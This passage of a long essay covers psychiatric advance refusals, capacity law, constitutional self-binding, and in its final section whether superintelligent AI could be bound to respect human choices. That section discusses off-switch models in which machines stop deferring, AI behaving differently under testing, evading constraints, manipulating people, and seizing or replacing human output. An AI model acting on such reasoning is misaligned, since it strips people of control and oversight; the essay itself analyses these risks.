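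The signer can also choose what should happen if he revokes the document after losing capacity. He can have the revocation count, have staff ignore it, have the court take his instructions into account, or leave the question open. Most laws set one rule for everyone. Jonas might let his revocation count so that he could accept help later, whereas Ruth would want staff to ignore hers.

### The ruling of 8 June 2021

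In the leading German case, a man declared in writing in January 2015 that no one could give him antipsychotics against his will. From October of that year he was in a secure psychiatric unit in Bavaria, at first temporarily and then, after criminal proceedings, permanently. The hospital said he had paranoid schizophrenia and would very probably suffer irreversible brain damage if treatment was delayed further. Local courts authorised injections. In 2018 one of them took his refusal into account but decided it did not prevent further treatment.

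The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 June 2021* reversed those decisions. The lower courts had weighed his refusal against the state's duty to protect his health and help him regain his freedom. The Constitutional Court held that courts may not do this if a person validly refused a treatment while he had capacity, and that the state cannot then impose the treatment for his own good. He has a "freedom to be ill", even if he may never be released as a result.

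Before applying this rule, a court has to ask first whether the person had capacity when he made the refusal, and then whether the document is specific enough and covers the present situation, including what may happen without treatment, such as chronic illness or longer detention. He does not need medical expertise to write it, but a request for "dignified" treatment would be too vague. Someone must also keep checking that the refusal still fits his circumstances.

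The Federal Constitutional Court said that when such a serious interference is at stake, remaining doubts about the facts, including past capacity, should generally not count against the person. So if the evidence about Jonas's capacity on the day he signed were evenly balanced, his refusal would probably stand in Germany, though it would fail on Ruck Keene's approach in England. DGPPN is more cautious. It argues that the person's right to life and health is also at stake and that courts must decide case by case which interference is worse.

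The state still has a duty to protect other people inside the hospital when a patient has refused treatment, so a court may authorise treatment to protect staff and other patients if it is proportionate. The risk that the patient will commit crimes after release is not a sufficient reason to treat him, because the hospital can protect the public by keeping him locked up without treatment.

This exception could be wide in practice. An antipsychotic that stops a patient from attacking nurses also treats his psychosis, and DGPPN says it is unsettled whether drugs given to protect others may also serve to treat the patient. Even when the exception applies, staff choosing the least severe measure must take into account any preferences in his document, such as being strapped down rather than isolated, or having one drug rather than another.

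The Constitutional Court sent the case back without deciding whether doctors could go on treating this man. The lower courts had not properly examined his capacity in 2015 or whether his document covered treatment in a secure unit, and the hospital had not argued that other people needed protection.

The court's reasoning is consistent, but a hospital may have to hold a man for years without giving him an available drug that might get him released. Gloeckler and Scholten note that German clinicians lack guidance for such cases. The result is still defensible, because a patient who has thought about this possibility and prefers confinement to antipsychotics has made a choice about his own life. The rule would be much harder to defend if the court did not require that he understood the consequences.

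### Article 12 of the disability convention

German law lets Jonas's earlier refusal govern after he has lost capacity, but it does not treat him as capable. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Germany ratified in 2009, may go further. Article 12 requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. It differs from capacity as English law defines it, which the UN calls mental capacity.

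In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 to mean that a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, never justifies taking away someone's legal capacity. The committee argued that states apply tests like the one in England's Mental Capacity Act in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that these tests wrongly assume assessors can accurately judge how another person's mind works.

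The committee wants states to replace substitute decisions with support, such as help with understanding information or communicating a choice. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences rather than on their best interests.

The committee also says that the person making an advance plan should decide when it starts and ends, and write both into the document. A finding that they lack mental capacity should not be the trigger. English and German advance refusals do not meet this standard, because they apply only once capacity is lost. Under the committee's rule, Jonas could choose a trigger such as "when I have not answered my sister's calls for three days".

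If states followed the committee, Jonas would hardly need a psychiatric will, because his refusal on the day would be enough. Ruth's position is less clear. She could write that her directive ends after 21 days, but the committee also says states must respect a disabled person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis. If she still has full legal capacity on the ward, her objection looks like a valid revocation. The committee does not say whether she may give up the power to revoke.

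Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's position threatens other rights of people with mental disabilities, including their rights to health and life. Someone who stops eating because he believes his food is poisoned may die while others offer him support. Legal capacity also brings liabilities. If Jonas always has it, he may have to honour a sale he agreed to while psychotic, and he may lose the protection that criminal law gives people who did not understand what they were doing.

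Defenders of the committee reply that doctors have often used such extreme cases to justify compulsion for people who were nowhere near death. They add that support has rarely been properly tested, because clinicians can always fall back on force. Both points are reasons to use compulsion less, but they leave open what to do for the man who refuses food when support has failed.

The committee's criticisms of capacity tests also vary in strength. A legislature could meet the charge of discrimination by applying one test to everybody, with or without a diagnosis. The claim that nobody can judge another person's mind would also rule out court decisions about whether a defendant intended to kill or a seller meant to deceive. Courts make these decisions routinely, and few people think they should stop because they sometimes make mistakes.

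The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed a reading of the convention that might help Ruth. He distinguishes a person's will, meaning her settled commitments, from her preferences at a particular moment, and gives priority to her will when the two conflict. But someone then has to decide which of her statements expresses her will, and that looks much like the capacity assessment the committee wanted to abolish.

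The committee's interpretations do not bind national courts. Canada ratified the convention with a reservation allowing it to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. Germany has moved some way towards the committee's view. According to the DGPPN, the convention's requirements led to much stricter conditions for compulsory measures in federal and state law.

But a German law that banned all compulsory treatment would probably also be unconstitutional. *Allowing coercive medical treatment only in respect of persons under custodianship* (2016) summarises a Federal Constitutional Court order about patients in open hospital wards who could not move about without help. The law allowed compulsory treatment only for people confined in an institution, so doctors could not treat these patients against their present wishes, even when they urgently needed treatment. The court held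 that this gap violated the state's duty to protect them. It considered the UN committee's views but found no answer there about what should happen to helpless people who cannot form a free will. A person can, however, give up the state's protection for himself.

### Who judges whether the presumption has been rebutted?

The presumption of capacity in English law is rebuttable, meaning that evidence can overturn it. An irrebuttable presumption holds whatever the evidence. For example, English law presumes that no child under ten can be guilty of a crime, however well a particular nine-year-old understood what he was doing.

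How much a rebuttable presumption of capacity protects Jonas depends on who judges the evidence, even if the law requires strong proof that he lacks capacity. If the psychiatrist who wants to treat him also decides whether the proof is strong enough, the presumption may do little more than require a longer written justification. An independent judge is a better safeguard, but she will probably rely on a psychiatrist's report. Jonas fears psychiatric judgement itself, and a higher standard of proof does not remove it.

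An irrebuttable presumption of capacity would prevent anyone from questioning a person's capacity, even when he would have wanted them to. Suppose Jonas signs a document requiring everyone to treat him as capable at all times. Two years later, a brain infection makes him delirious and he pulls out the drip that is giving him antibiotics. When he signed, he was thinking of psychiatrists, and he would have wanted the antibiotics. If nobody may ask whether he has lost capacity, the doctors must accept his refusal. They could treat him if they read the document as covering only psychiatric illness, but then someone would have to decide which kind of illness he has, and the document forbids anyone to diagnose a psychiatric one.

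It also would not end disputes about his capacity. People who want to treat Jonas can argue that he lacked capacity when he signed, as the first stage of the German review allows. The law could bar that argument too, but it would then enforce documents that people signed while psychotic or under pressure from a relative. Some judgement about capacity is hard to avoid, and the document's main effect is to change when someone makes that judgement.

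With a trigger based on events, as the committee recommends, nobody has to judge Jonas's mind. Someone still has to establish that he has not answered the phone for three days, but that is easier to check than whether he can weigh information. However, he has to guess years ahead which events will matter, and his plan never starts if he stops eating while still answering every call.

| Arrangement | Who decides? | What is likely to go wrong? |
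|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | A clinician or judge | They overrule Jonas when he could have decided |
| Irrebuttable presumption | Nobody, once the document is valid | He gets no help even when he would have wanted it |
| A trigger based on events | Whoever checks whether they happened | Something happens that he did not foresee |
| An assessor he has named | Someone he trusts | That person is biased, frightened or unavailable |

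### Naming one's own assessor

Jonas might accept that somebody has to judge his capacity but want to choose who. The American Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have adopted, already allows this for financial matters. A person can arrange for an agent to take over his finances if he becomes incapacitated, and can name who will certify that he has. If he names nobody, a doctor or psychologist usually decides.

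Psychiatry is a harder case. An agent who takes over someone's finances too early can do harm, but a court can often restore the money. A named assessor who misjudges Jonas may send him to a locked ward while he still has capacity, or let him die after he has lost it.

One safer arrangement would require both a public psychiatrist and Jonas's friend Lena, who has known him for twenty years, to agree that he lacks capacity before anyone treats him by force. Suppose, for illustration, that when Jonas has capacity, the psychiatrist wrongly finds that he lacks it 20% of the time and Lena does so 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 2% of the time. But suppose that when he lacks capacity, the psychiatrist fails to recognize this 10% of the time and Lena 30%. Both will then recognize it only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), so Jonas will go without help in 37%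 of those cases, compared with 10% if the psychiatrist decided alone.

Lena's veto therefore prevents 18 wrongful interventions in every 100 occasions when Jonas has capacity, and blocks 27 justified ones in every 100 when he lacks it. If the two situations are equally common, her veto is worth having only if he thinks a wrongful intervention is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed one. Jonas may well think so, but Ruth would not. In reality, Lena and the person whose decision she can veto would be reacting to the same behaviour, so their mistakes would overlap and the veto would prevent fewer wrongful interventions.

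Lena may also not be the independent judge Jonas hopes for. She may be afraid of losing his friendship, or so opposed to psychiatry that she would never find him incapable, in which case he has in effect signed an irrebuttable presumption of capacity. Advice accompanying an earlier German version of the psychiatric will suggested choosing a trusted person who had never been a psychiatric patient, because of prevailing social attitudes. Former patients may understand Jonas's fears best but also be the people a court is least likely to believe.

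Jonas might also try to dismiss Lena in the middle of an episode, and someone would then have to decide whether he had the capacity to do so. If Lena decides, he can never get rid of her when he needs to, and if the psychiatrist decides, the veto is worth little. A waiting period would avoid the question. Jonas could dismiss Lena at any time, but the dismissal would take effect a month later, and only if he hadn't changed his mind. A deputy he had already named would then replace her.

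Bielby explores a related idea, in which a patient shares legal capacity with someone she trusts. His proposals concern Ulysses arrangements that bind a patient who still has capacity. English law is an obstacle, since Mr Justice Munby held in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* that a condition making an advance directive irrevocable is void. Bielby suggests the law might still accept an arrangement that constrains a later choice but can still be revoked. A waiting period for dismissing Lena is one such constraint.

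Giving a named assessor a veto is therefore workable for patients who endanger only themselves, with an exception for emergencies. Lena should not be the only judge, and she should have to meet Jonas before deciding. The emergency exception would be the hardest part to draft. If it covers any serious deterioration, doctors can bypass Lena whenever they disagree with her, but if it covers only an immediate threat to life, Jonas may lose his flat and his customers before anyone can act against her advice.

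## Can a people bind its successors?

Jonas's waiting period for dismissing Lena has a counterpart in politics. Nearly every country makes its constitution harder to change than ordinary law, so that voters cannot discard the basic rules on impulse. Many writers have compared this to Ulysses at the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster quotes an early version from Spinoza, who thought kings followed Ulysses's example when they told their judges to ignore any royal command that broke established law.

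*Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) collects later comparisons of constitutions to self-binding. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions chains that men put on in "their sane moments" to avoid killing themselves in a frenzy. Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk. He meant that a constitution puts the people's long-term aims ahead of their immediate ones without limiting their will absolutely.

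A people bound by a constitution differs in three ways from Peter, who binds himself while sober to control what he does when drunk. Most citizens who live under a constitution never consented to it, they have not lost capacity when they ask to change it, and together they can usually undo it by force or by refusing to obey.

### Elster's two positions

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster suggested that an electorate might use periodic elections to protect itself from its own impulsiveness, because citizens who could recall their representatives at any moment would keep reversing their plans. Even in that book, he had doubts about saying that a society binds "itself".

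The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip told his friend Elster that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. *Ulises revisitado*, Elster's essay in self-criticism, calls this extreme but probably closer to the truth than his own earlier view. His example comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly remembered this, and in the constitution of 1791 it barred the king, who had no part in making the rule, from stationing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without the legislature's permission.

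A majority can also bind its successors. Suppose 51% of an assembly want to protect property owners but expect to be outnumbered soon. They adopt the protection by simple majority and require a 67% vote to repeal it. A generation later, 60% of voters and their representatives want to repeal it but can't. Any minority above 33% can keep the protection in force, although the 51% who adopted it would have been too few to repeal it.

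If adoption had also required 67%, the original 51% majority could not have passed the constitution. But assemblies usually adopt constitutions by simple majority, and even with matching thresholds, the later 60% majority could not change a constitution that had first passed with 70%.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster called his earlier remark about elections a mistake, since "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". He also saw a deeper problem with comparing a society to a person who binds himself. Such a person has a part that plans ahead and can restrain his impulses. In a society, no group has an inherent claim to speak for everyone's long-term interest, though educated elites used to think they did.

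Elster did not abandon the idea altogether. In 1989–90 the Hungarian assembly created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws, and he counts this as a real case of legislators limiting themselves.

### Citizens who never agreed

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living", he wrote, meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden it for the next. He thought that if Louis XV's generation had borrowed money, spent it on food and drink, and promised the lenders perpetual interest starting 19 years later, its successors would owe nothing.

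Jefferson derived the 19 years from French mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive on any day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He argued that every constitution and law expires after that time. He thought an expiry date left people freer than the power to repeal laws they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal much harder than it sounds.

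Jefferson's own figures raise a problem for his 19-year limit. In his model, about 5% of adults die each year and are replaced by people who have just come of age. If 51% of adults vote for a law, and supporters and opponents die at the same rate, then a year later only about 48% of living adults will have voted for it. So if a law needs the votes of a living majority, some laws should lapse within months. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why all laws should lapse after 19 years.

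Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government. Property would lose value as the date approached. The obstacles that make repeal difficult could also stop people from renewing a law they wanted to keep.

He also pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. If one generation borrows to repel an invasion, later ones benefit, so it is fair for them to pay a share as long as the debts they inherit do not exceed the benefits.

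Madison's best argument was that majority rule itself depends on tacit consent. Nobody is born having agreed that 51% may decide for the other 49%. If silence could never count as consent, every new adult would have to accept that rule expressly before a majority could bind him. Madison concluded that people tacitly assent to established laws where "no positive dissent appears".

This shows that Jefferson's living majority also depends on an inherited rule. But tacit assent does little to justify binding the 60%, who openly dissent. Madison could say that they still accept the amendment procedure, much as people who lose an election accept the electoral system. That argument is more convincing if they once had a realistic chance to change the procedure, but the people who wrote the 67% rule may have made sure they never had one.

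Some defenders of constitutions avoid the problem of consent by treating the people as a single body that includes past and future citizens. As Rothwell reports, Ronald Dworkin compared a citizen to a member of a team, who shares in its defeats even if he played no part in them. On this view the people bound itself. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that such a collective self exists. If it does, it faces the same puzzle as someone who makes a promise to herself. She can release herself from the promise, and presumably the people could too.

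### Nobody is drunk

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a nation that rests its laws on consent should let a minority block amendments, and answers that some constraints make democracy possible. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarises Holmes's argument that individuals cannot act together until they settle how to decide, and will never decide anything if the method is always open to challenge. For example, a parliament of 300 members who cannot agree whether 151 votes are enough will not pass a budget. Holmes compares constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts speakers but lets them communicate.

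Waldron replied that choosing a voting procedure differs from what Ulysses did, because Ulysses ruled out one particular act, while a procedure leaves the result open. Holmes's argument therefore works well for rules about how to hold elections and count votes, but it does not justify preventing a majority from changing property rights or abandoning a balanced budget. Nor does it favour a threshold of 67% over one of 51%, since both give a definite answer.

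Waldron mainly objects to treating the later majority as weak-willed. The 60% in the example have considered how far property rights should limit taxation and reached a different conclusion from their predecessors. Estlund points out in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* that Waldron claims political disagreement is both pervasive and reasonable. Calling the earlier majority sober and the later one drunk assumes that the earlier one was right, which is the point in dispute.

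Elster observes that countries tend to write or revise constitutions during crises, when they cannot wait. The comparison could therefore be reversed, with Peter drunk when he wrote the rule and sober when he wanted to repeal it.

Waldron also objects to the role of judges. Ulysses gave his crew exact orders, but constitutions typically state abstract principles, and judges have to work out what those principles forbid. They disagree about this as much as legislators do, and they also settle it by voting.

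Electorates sometimes panic, but Waldron thinks a delay would deal with that. Suppose 60% demand the repeal of a civil liberty after a terrorist attack, and only 45% still want it a year later. A one-year delay would protect the liberty as well as a 67% threshold would. If 60% still want the repeal after a year, they are probably not panicking, and the repeal can go ahead.

Waldron has said that anyone who thinks constitutional constraints are like Ulysses' self-binding "is an idiot". Wil Waluchow used the word "idiot" in the subtitle of *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), which defends judicial review by treating a charter of rights as developing over time, like the common law. On this view, past generations constrain the present less, but judges have more to decide, and Waldron objects to that as well.

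Kis accepts that later citizens are not irrational and that judges use their own judgement. He argues that calm, public-spirited people could still have reason to bind themselves if one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against parliaments, which Waldron supports, because representatives, like judges, are a tiny part of the population and do not take binding instructions from voters.

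Waldron can answer that voters can remove representatives at the next election but usually cannot remove judges. Kis is right that self-binding does not require anyone to go mad, but a procedure that makes better decisions is a weaker reason for overruling people than a loss of capacity. Ruth's psychiatrist may well make better decisions about her health than she does, but he must accept her refusal while she has capacity. Nobody has devised a capacity test for an electorate, and the electorate's opponents would be the most eager to apply one.

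### Supermajorities, delays and outside courts

Countries use several devices to make a constitution hard to change, often in combination.

| Device | Example | What can a later majority do? |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Two thirds of parliament, in many countries | Win over part of the minority |
| Delay | Sweden requires two successive parliaments to agree | Wait, and win the next election |
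| Consent of regions | Most changes in Canada need two thirds of the provinces, with half the population | Persuade enough provinces |
| Unamendable clause | Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law | Replace the whole constitution |
| Treaty or outside court | An international human rights court | Leave the treaty or defy the ruling |

A country can also accept a delay in place of a larger majority. In Bulgaria, Elster writes, a constitutional amendment passes if three quarters of all members of parliament support it in three votes on different days. If it gets fewer votes but more than two thirds, its supporters can reintroduce it after two to five months and pass it with two thirds.

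These devices work only if a simple majority cannot remove them. In post-communist Poland, an ordinary statute required a two-thirds vote for parliament to overturn decisions of the constitutional court. Since parliament could amend the statute by simple majority, the requirement gave those decisions almost no protection.

There are reasons to require supermajorities even if voters never act rashly. Elster gives most weight to stability, because people plan and invest for longer if they expect their basic rights to last. A high threshold can also stop a country from replacing its constitutions in an endless cycle. Suppose 40% of voters rank three constitutions in the order A, B, C, another 35% prefer B, C, A, and the remaining 25% prefer C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. Under simple majority rule, every constitution would lose to another.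 If change takes 64%, C cannot replace A, and the cycle stops. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that a 64% rule prevents all such cycles, given fairly weak limits on how voters' preferences vary.

These arguments support a high threshold for the basic form of government. They say little about which rights or policies should share that protection.

Article 79(3) forbids amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or Germany's division into states, even if every member of parliament votes for them. The Federal Constitutional Court can declare such an amendment unconstitutional. Elster notes that Article 79(3) does not list itself among the protected provisions. It is therefore unclear whether parliament could delete the clause first and then amend whatever it had protected.

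Elster thinks ethnic and religious minorities deserve absolute protection of this kind, since a large enough majority can always get past a supermajority rule. But framers often share the prejudices they would need to guard against. Many members of the Bulgarian assembly of 1991 were hostile to the country's Turks, and they wrote the weakest minority protections of any new constitution in Eastern Europe. Even those owed much to pressure from the Council of Europe.

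Outside bodies can restrain a majority that would never restrain itself. Kis describes a proposal to let international human rights courts make rulings that bind domestic legislatures. A government that freely joins such a court is at least partly binding itself, although later governments inherit the obligation. It is different when outsiders impose the rules, as American occupation forces did when they wrote Japan's 1946 constitution.

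### Breaking the bond

Ruth cannot leave a locked ward by changing her mind, but a nation's commitments are enforced by judges, soldiers and officials who are mostly its own citizens and may also want to abandon them. Elster says that nothing outside a society can make it keep its commitments, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and even they can only make breaking a commitment more expensive.

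In 1962 Charles de Gaulle wanted French voters to elect the president directly. He bypassed the constitution's amendment procedures and called a referendum under an article that most legal experts thought did not apply. Voters approved the change, and it has lasted.

A government can also suffer from being too free to change its policies. When China's leaders liberalised farming in the 1980s, farmers did not know whether the policy would last, and many spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them. The leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but they held all the power, so nobody could have held them to it. To bind itself firmly, a state needs an enforcer it cannot easily overrule. If that enforcer were a superintelligent system, later citizens might have no way to undo the commitment.

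Rothwell argues that a commitment can bind people without making it impossible for them to break it. She takes an example from Elster's first book, in which a smoker tells his friends that he is giving up. He can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic remarks if he does. Similarly, a government can ignore its constitution, but its citizens and other countries will treat this as serious. Rothwell also denies that people must choose their commitments, so she thinks a constitution can bind citizens who never agreed to it. She accepts that this is undemocratic and says that this is the purpose of a constitution. Her account explains why governments usually comply, but the 60% could accept all of it and still ask why they should put up with the rule.

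Alexis de Tocqueville, who served on the committee that drafted the French constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make change easy and orderly than to try to make a form of government last for ever. He compared the French to lunatics who are left untied because restraint might enrage them. If 60% of a country wants to repeal a rule but cannot do so lawfully, some of them will start to consider unlawful means.

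## Could humanity secure a lasting presumption of capacity from superintelligent systems?

Hardly anyone has written about this exact question. The proposal is that people, while they still hold power, require superintelligent systems (AI systems that exceed human ability in practically every domain) to treat them as competent to run their own lives, even when they choose unwisely. The closest work is Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), which imagines an AI system placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, the American arrangement in which a court gives someone else control of a person's life. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what a person says they want, and lists this among "underexplored" challenges. Most of the other relevant work is about off switches, promises between states or the economics of theft, so applying it to a presumption of capacity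 takes it beyond its original subject.

Krook's worry applies even if the machines are not hostile. He describes a self-driving car, programmed to prevent harm, that might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. The roads may be dangerous, but choosing to make an unwise trip would not show that she lacks capacity. Krook would reject the conservatorship even if it brought people better finances, careers and love lives. He compares it to that of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and daily schedule for 13 years while she kept touring.

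### Why people would need a presumption

A machine that aims only to benefit people may already have a reason to let them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action would benefit a particular human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. If she always knows what is good for her, she will allow good actions and stop bad ones, so the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

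Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob's estimate of its value to her is spread evenly from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. But if Rob's estimate is spread evenly from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob gains very little by asking.

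That small gain disappears if Alice sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. But most adults might resemble the toddler to a superintelligent system. Krook reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has compared future AI systems and people to an adult talking to a three-year-old.

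A simplified version of the game shows when a machine would stop deferring. Suppose it gives probability p to an action being worth +10 to someone, and otherwise expects it to be worth −10. Acting is then worth 20p − 10. If it defers, the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e, so deferring is worth

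10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

When p is at least 0.5, deferring is better than acting only if the person's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the machine's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time | Deferring is better only if she is wrong less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
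| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

A presumption of capacity forbids the machine from acting on this comparison, just as Ruth's psychiatrist may not overrule her merely because he makes fewer mistakes. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the error of thinking that superior knowledge confers authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

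In this model, deferring never loses more than 10e by the machine's own estimate, however confident the machine becomes. For someone who is wrong 10% of the time, that is a loss of 1. The loss grows with the stakes, so it is trivial for hotels but could be terrible for a choice that might kill her. The presumption also protects people from overconfident machines. If a machine is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, acting is actually worth 4 and deferring is worth 6.

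Later work gives more reasons to doubt that machines would defer without such a rule. *The Off-Switch Game* assumed particular patterns of belief and human error, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any pattern. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when people make mistakes, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a finding by Milli and colleagues that a machine can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by obeying them.

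Neth adds that a machine might not value learning what people want, for example if it gives special weight to the risk of misleading evidence. It might also misunderstand their answers. If Rob's estimate runs from −10 to 90 and Rob mishears one answer in fifty, asking is worth about 39.7, which is less than booking without asking.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved that an AI system that observes everything a person observes has no need to defer to her, even if she is perfectly rational. A superintelligent system with better sensors and faster computation could come close to that position. Giving people more information would not reliably help, because Garber and colleagues also found cases in which doing so makes the AI defer less.

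People may also become worse at deciding. Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. This is only a correlation between self-reports. But if people lose practice at deciding while machines become more confident, both changes will favour overruling people.

A superintelligent system could also defeat the presumption by setting the test of capacity too high. Suppose it required a person to understand ten thousand pages of information before choosing a brain implant. No human could understand it all, so everyone would lack capacity for that decision, and probably for most other important ones. The guarantee would therefore have to limit the relevant information to what an ordinary adult can understand with help.

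### Trained values

People would most need a lasting presumption of capacity once they could no longer enforce it. Rost points out that legislatures can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor those bodies and take the power back. A superintelligent system might understand people far better than they understand it, which would make it harder to monitor the system and to take power back from it.

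In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that a penalty that deters a country today may seem trivial once that country is much more powerful, and that its intentions may change. Both difficulties would also apply to promises by AI systems.

Developers could try to train AI systems to care about human choice for its own sake, so that the systems would keep the promise even if breaking it carried no penalty. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), a speculative proposal, would make respect for human choice an AI's overriding constraint, ahead even of preserving life. When someone is unconscious, in shock or too young to decide, the AI would act on its own values. These exceptions are sensible, but if the AI judges who falls under them, it could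 widen them over time, so that "in shock" comes to include anyone recently bereaved, and later anyone who is angry.

It would also be hard to tell whether the training had worked. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that AI systems often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. A system might respect people's choices in every test and stop doing so once nobody could switch it off. Tests can imitate that situation, but people cannot actually give up control as a trial and take it back if the result is bad.

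### Passing the guarantee to each new generation

Even a system with the right values will eventually have a successor. Kolt observes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already writes code for more advanced AI systems. Each generation would have to build the guarantee into the next. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving it, the guarantee has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 handovers and about a 37% chance of surviving 100.

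Checks on each new system would help. Suppose three independent systems examine every successor and each catches nine faults in ten. The chance of an undetected failure at each handover then falls from 1% to 0.001%, and the guarantee will almost certainly survive 50 handovers. But systems trained in similar ways will tend to miss the same faults. A checker that has misunderstood the guarantee may approve a successor with the same misunderstanding.

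A successor might also reject the guarantee deliberately. Waldron's objection to constitutions seems to apply here, since the new system has not lost capacity and may know far more than the one that tried to bind it. But the guarantee is a promise to people, so only people can release AI systems from it. Similarly, a company's new director cannot cancel its debts just because she is cleverer than the last one. This answers the moral objection, but a successor powerful enough to break the promise would still need a reason to keep it.

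### Law and property

Creditors usually rely on the courts, but Kolt expects AI systems to write, interpret and enforce laws as well as being subject to them. He calls it "dizzyingly circular" to control them through rules they help to make. A statute might still declare that every adult has capacity while AI judges found exceptions in most cases. AI systems might also break the law in ways people could not detect. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman warns that a true superintelligence might evade any constraint, or manipulate people into doing what it wants.

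Some scholars would give legal rights to AI systems so that these systems gain from trading with people under the same rules. Kolt thinks this could backfire. Companies have used their legal status to shape the law in their favour, sometimes at society's expense, and AI systems could do the same.

Property could give people something to bargain with, as long as courts protected it. But people might let AI systems manage their property, and *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that the distinction between managing someone's property and owning it can quickly disappear in practice.

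A presumption of capacity could make this worse, because it entitles people to make bad bargains, even with a far better negotiator. A family could lose everything it owns through valid contracts. A rule that nobody may sell the last fifth of their wealth to an AI system would prevent that loss, but it would also treat people as less than fully competent to manage their property.

### An AI's own interest in people

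In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that even a system that gives no weight to human welfare may have reason to restrain itself. If people can neither punish the system nor escape it, it can seize everything they have produced, leaving them little reason to produce more, or it can take a moderate share every year.

For example, seizing might yield 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, while taxing yields 40 every year. If the system values next year's gains at a fraction d of this year's, taxing is at least as good when

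d ≥ (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 2/3.

Thompson expects a superintelligent system to be patient enough to meet this condition, since it has no natural lifespan.

This would keep people alive and working, which is much less than a presumption of capacity. Thompson accepts that the system could become a "rational slave-owner". Such an owner would have reason to feed a miner, but not to let him quit mining to write poetry.

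He comes closer to a presumption of capacity when he suggests the system might bind itself to clear limits, because people produce more when they trust it not to take everything. If people also worked better when free to run their own lives, the system might gain by guaranteeing that freedom. But it would have no reason to continue the guarantee once it stopped benefiting from it.

People might also stop being worth taxing, because they take up land and energy. If a region yields 40 a year in tax but would yield 50 if it were covered in solar panels, a patient system that cares only about output has reason to remove the people living there. This is true even if, as Thompson argues, a system that is better at everything could leave some work to people and use its own resources for harder tasks.

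Competition between AI systems would put people in a better position. In another version of Thompson's model, the local system takes less because people can move to a rival if it takes too much. By extension, people could move to a system that let them make their own decisions. This would protect their choices more directly, but only if the rivals did not collude and people were free to leave.

### A trusted arbiter

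Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some agreements can only be made early. As long as neither the United States nor China knows which of them will gain a decisive advantage from AI, both may prefer promising to share power rather than gambling on who gets it. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree.

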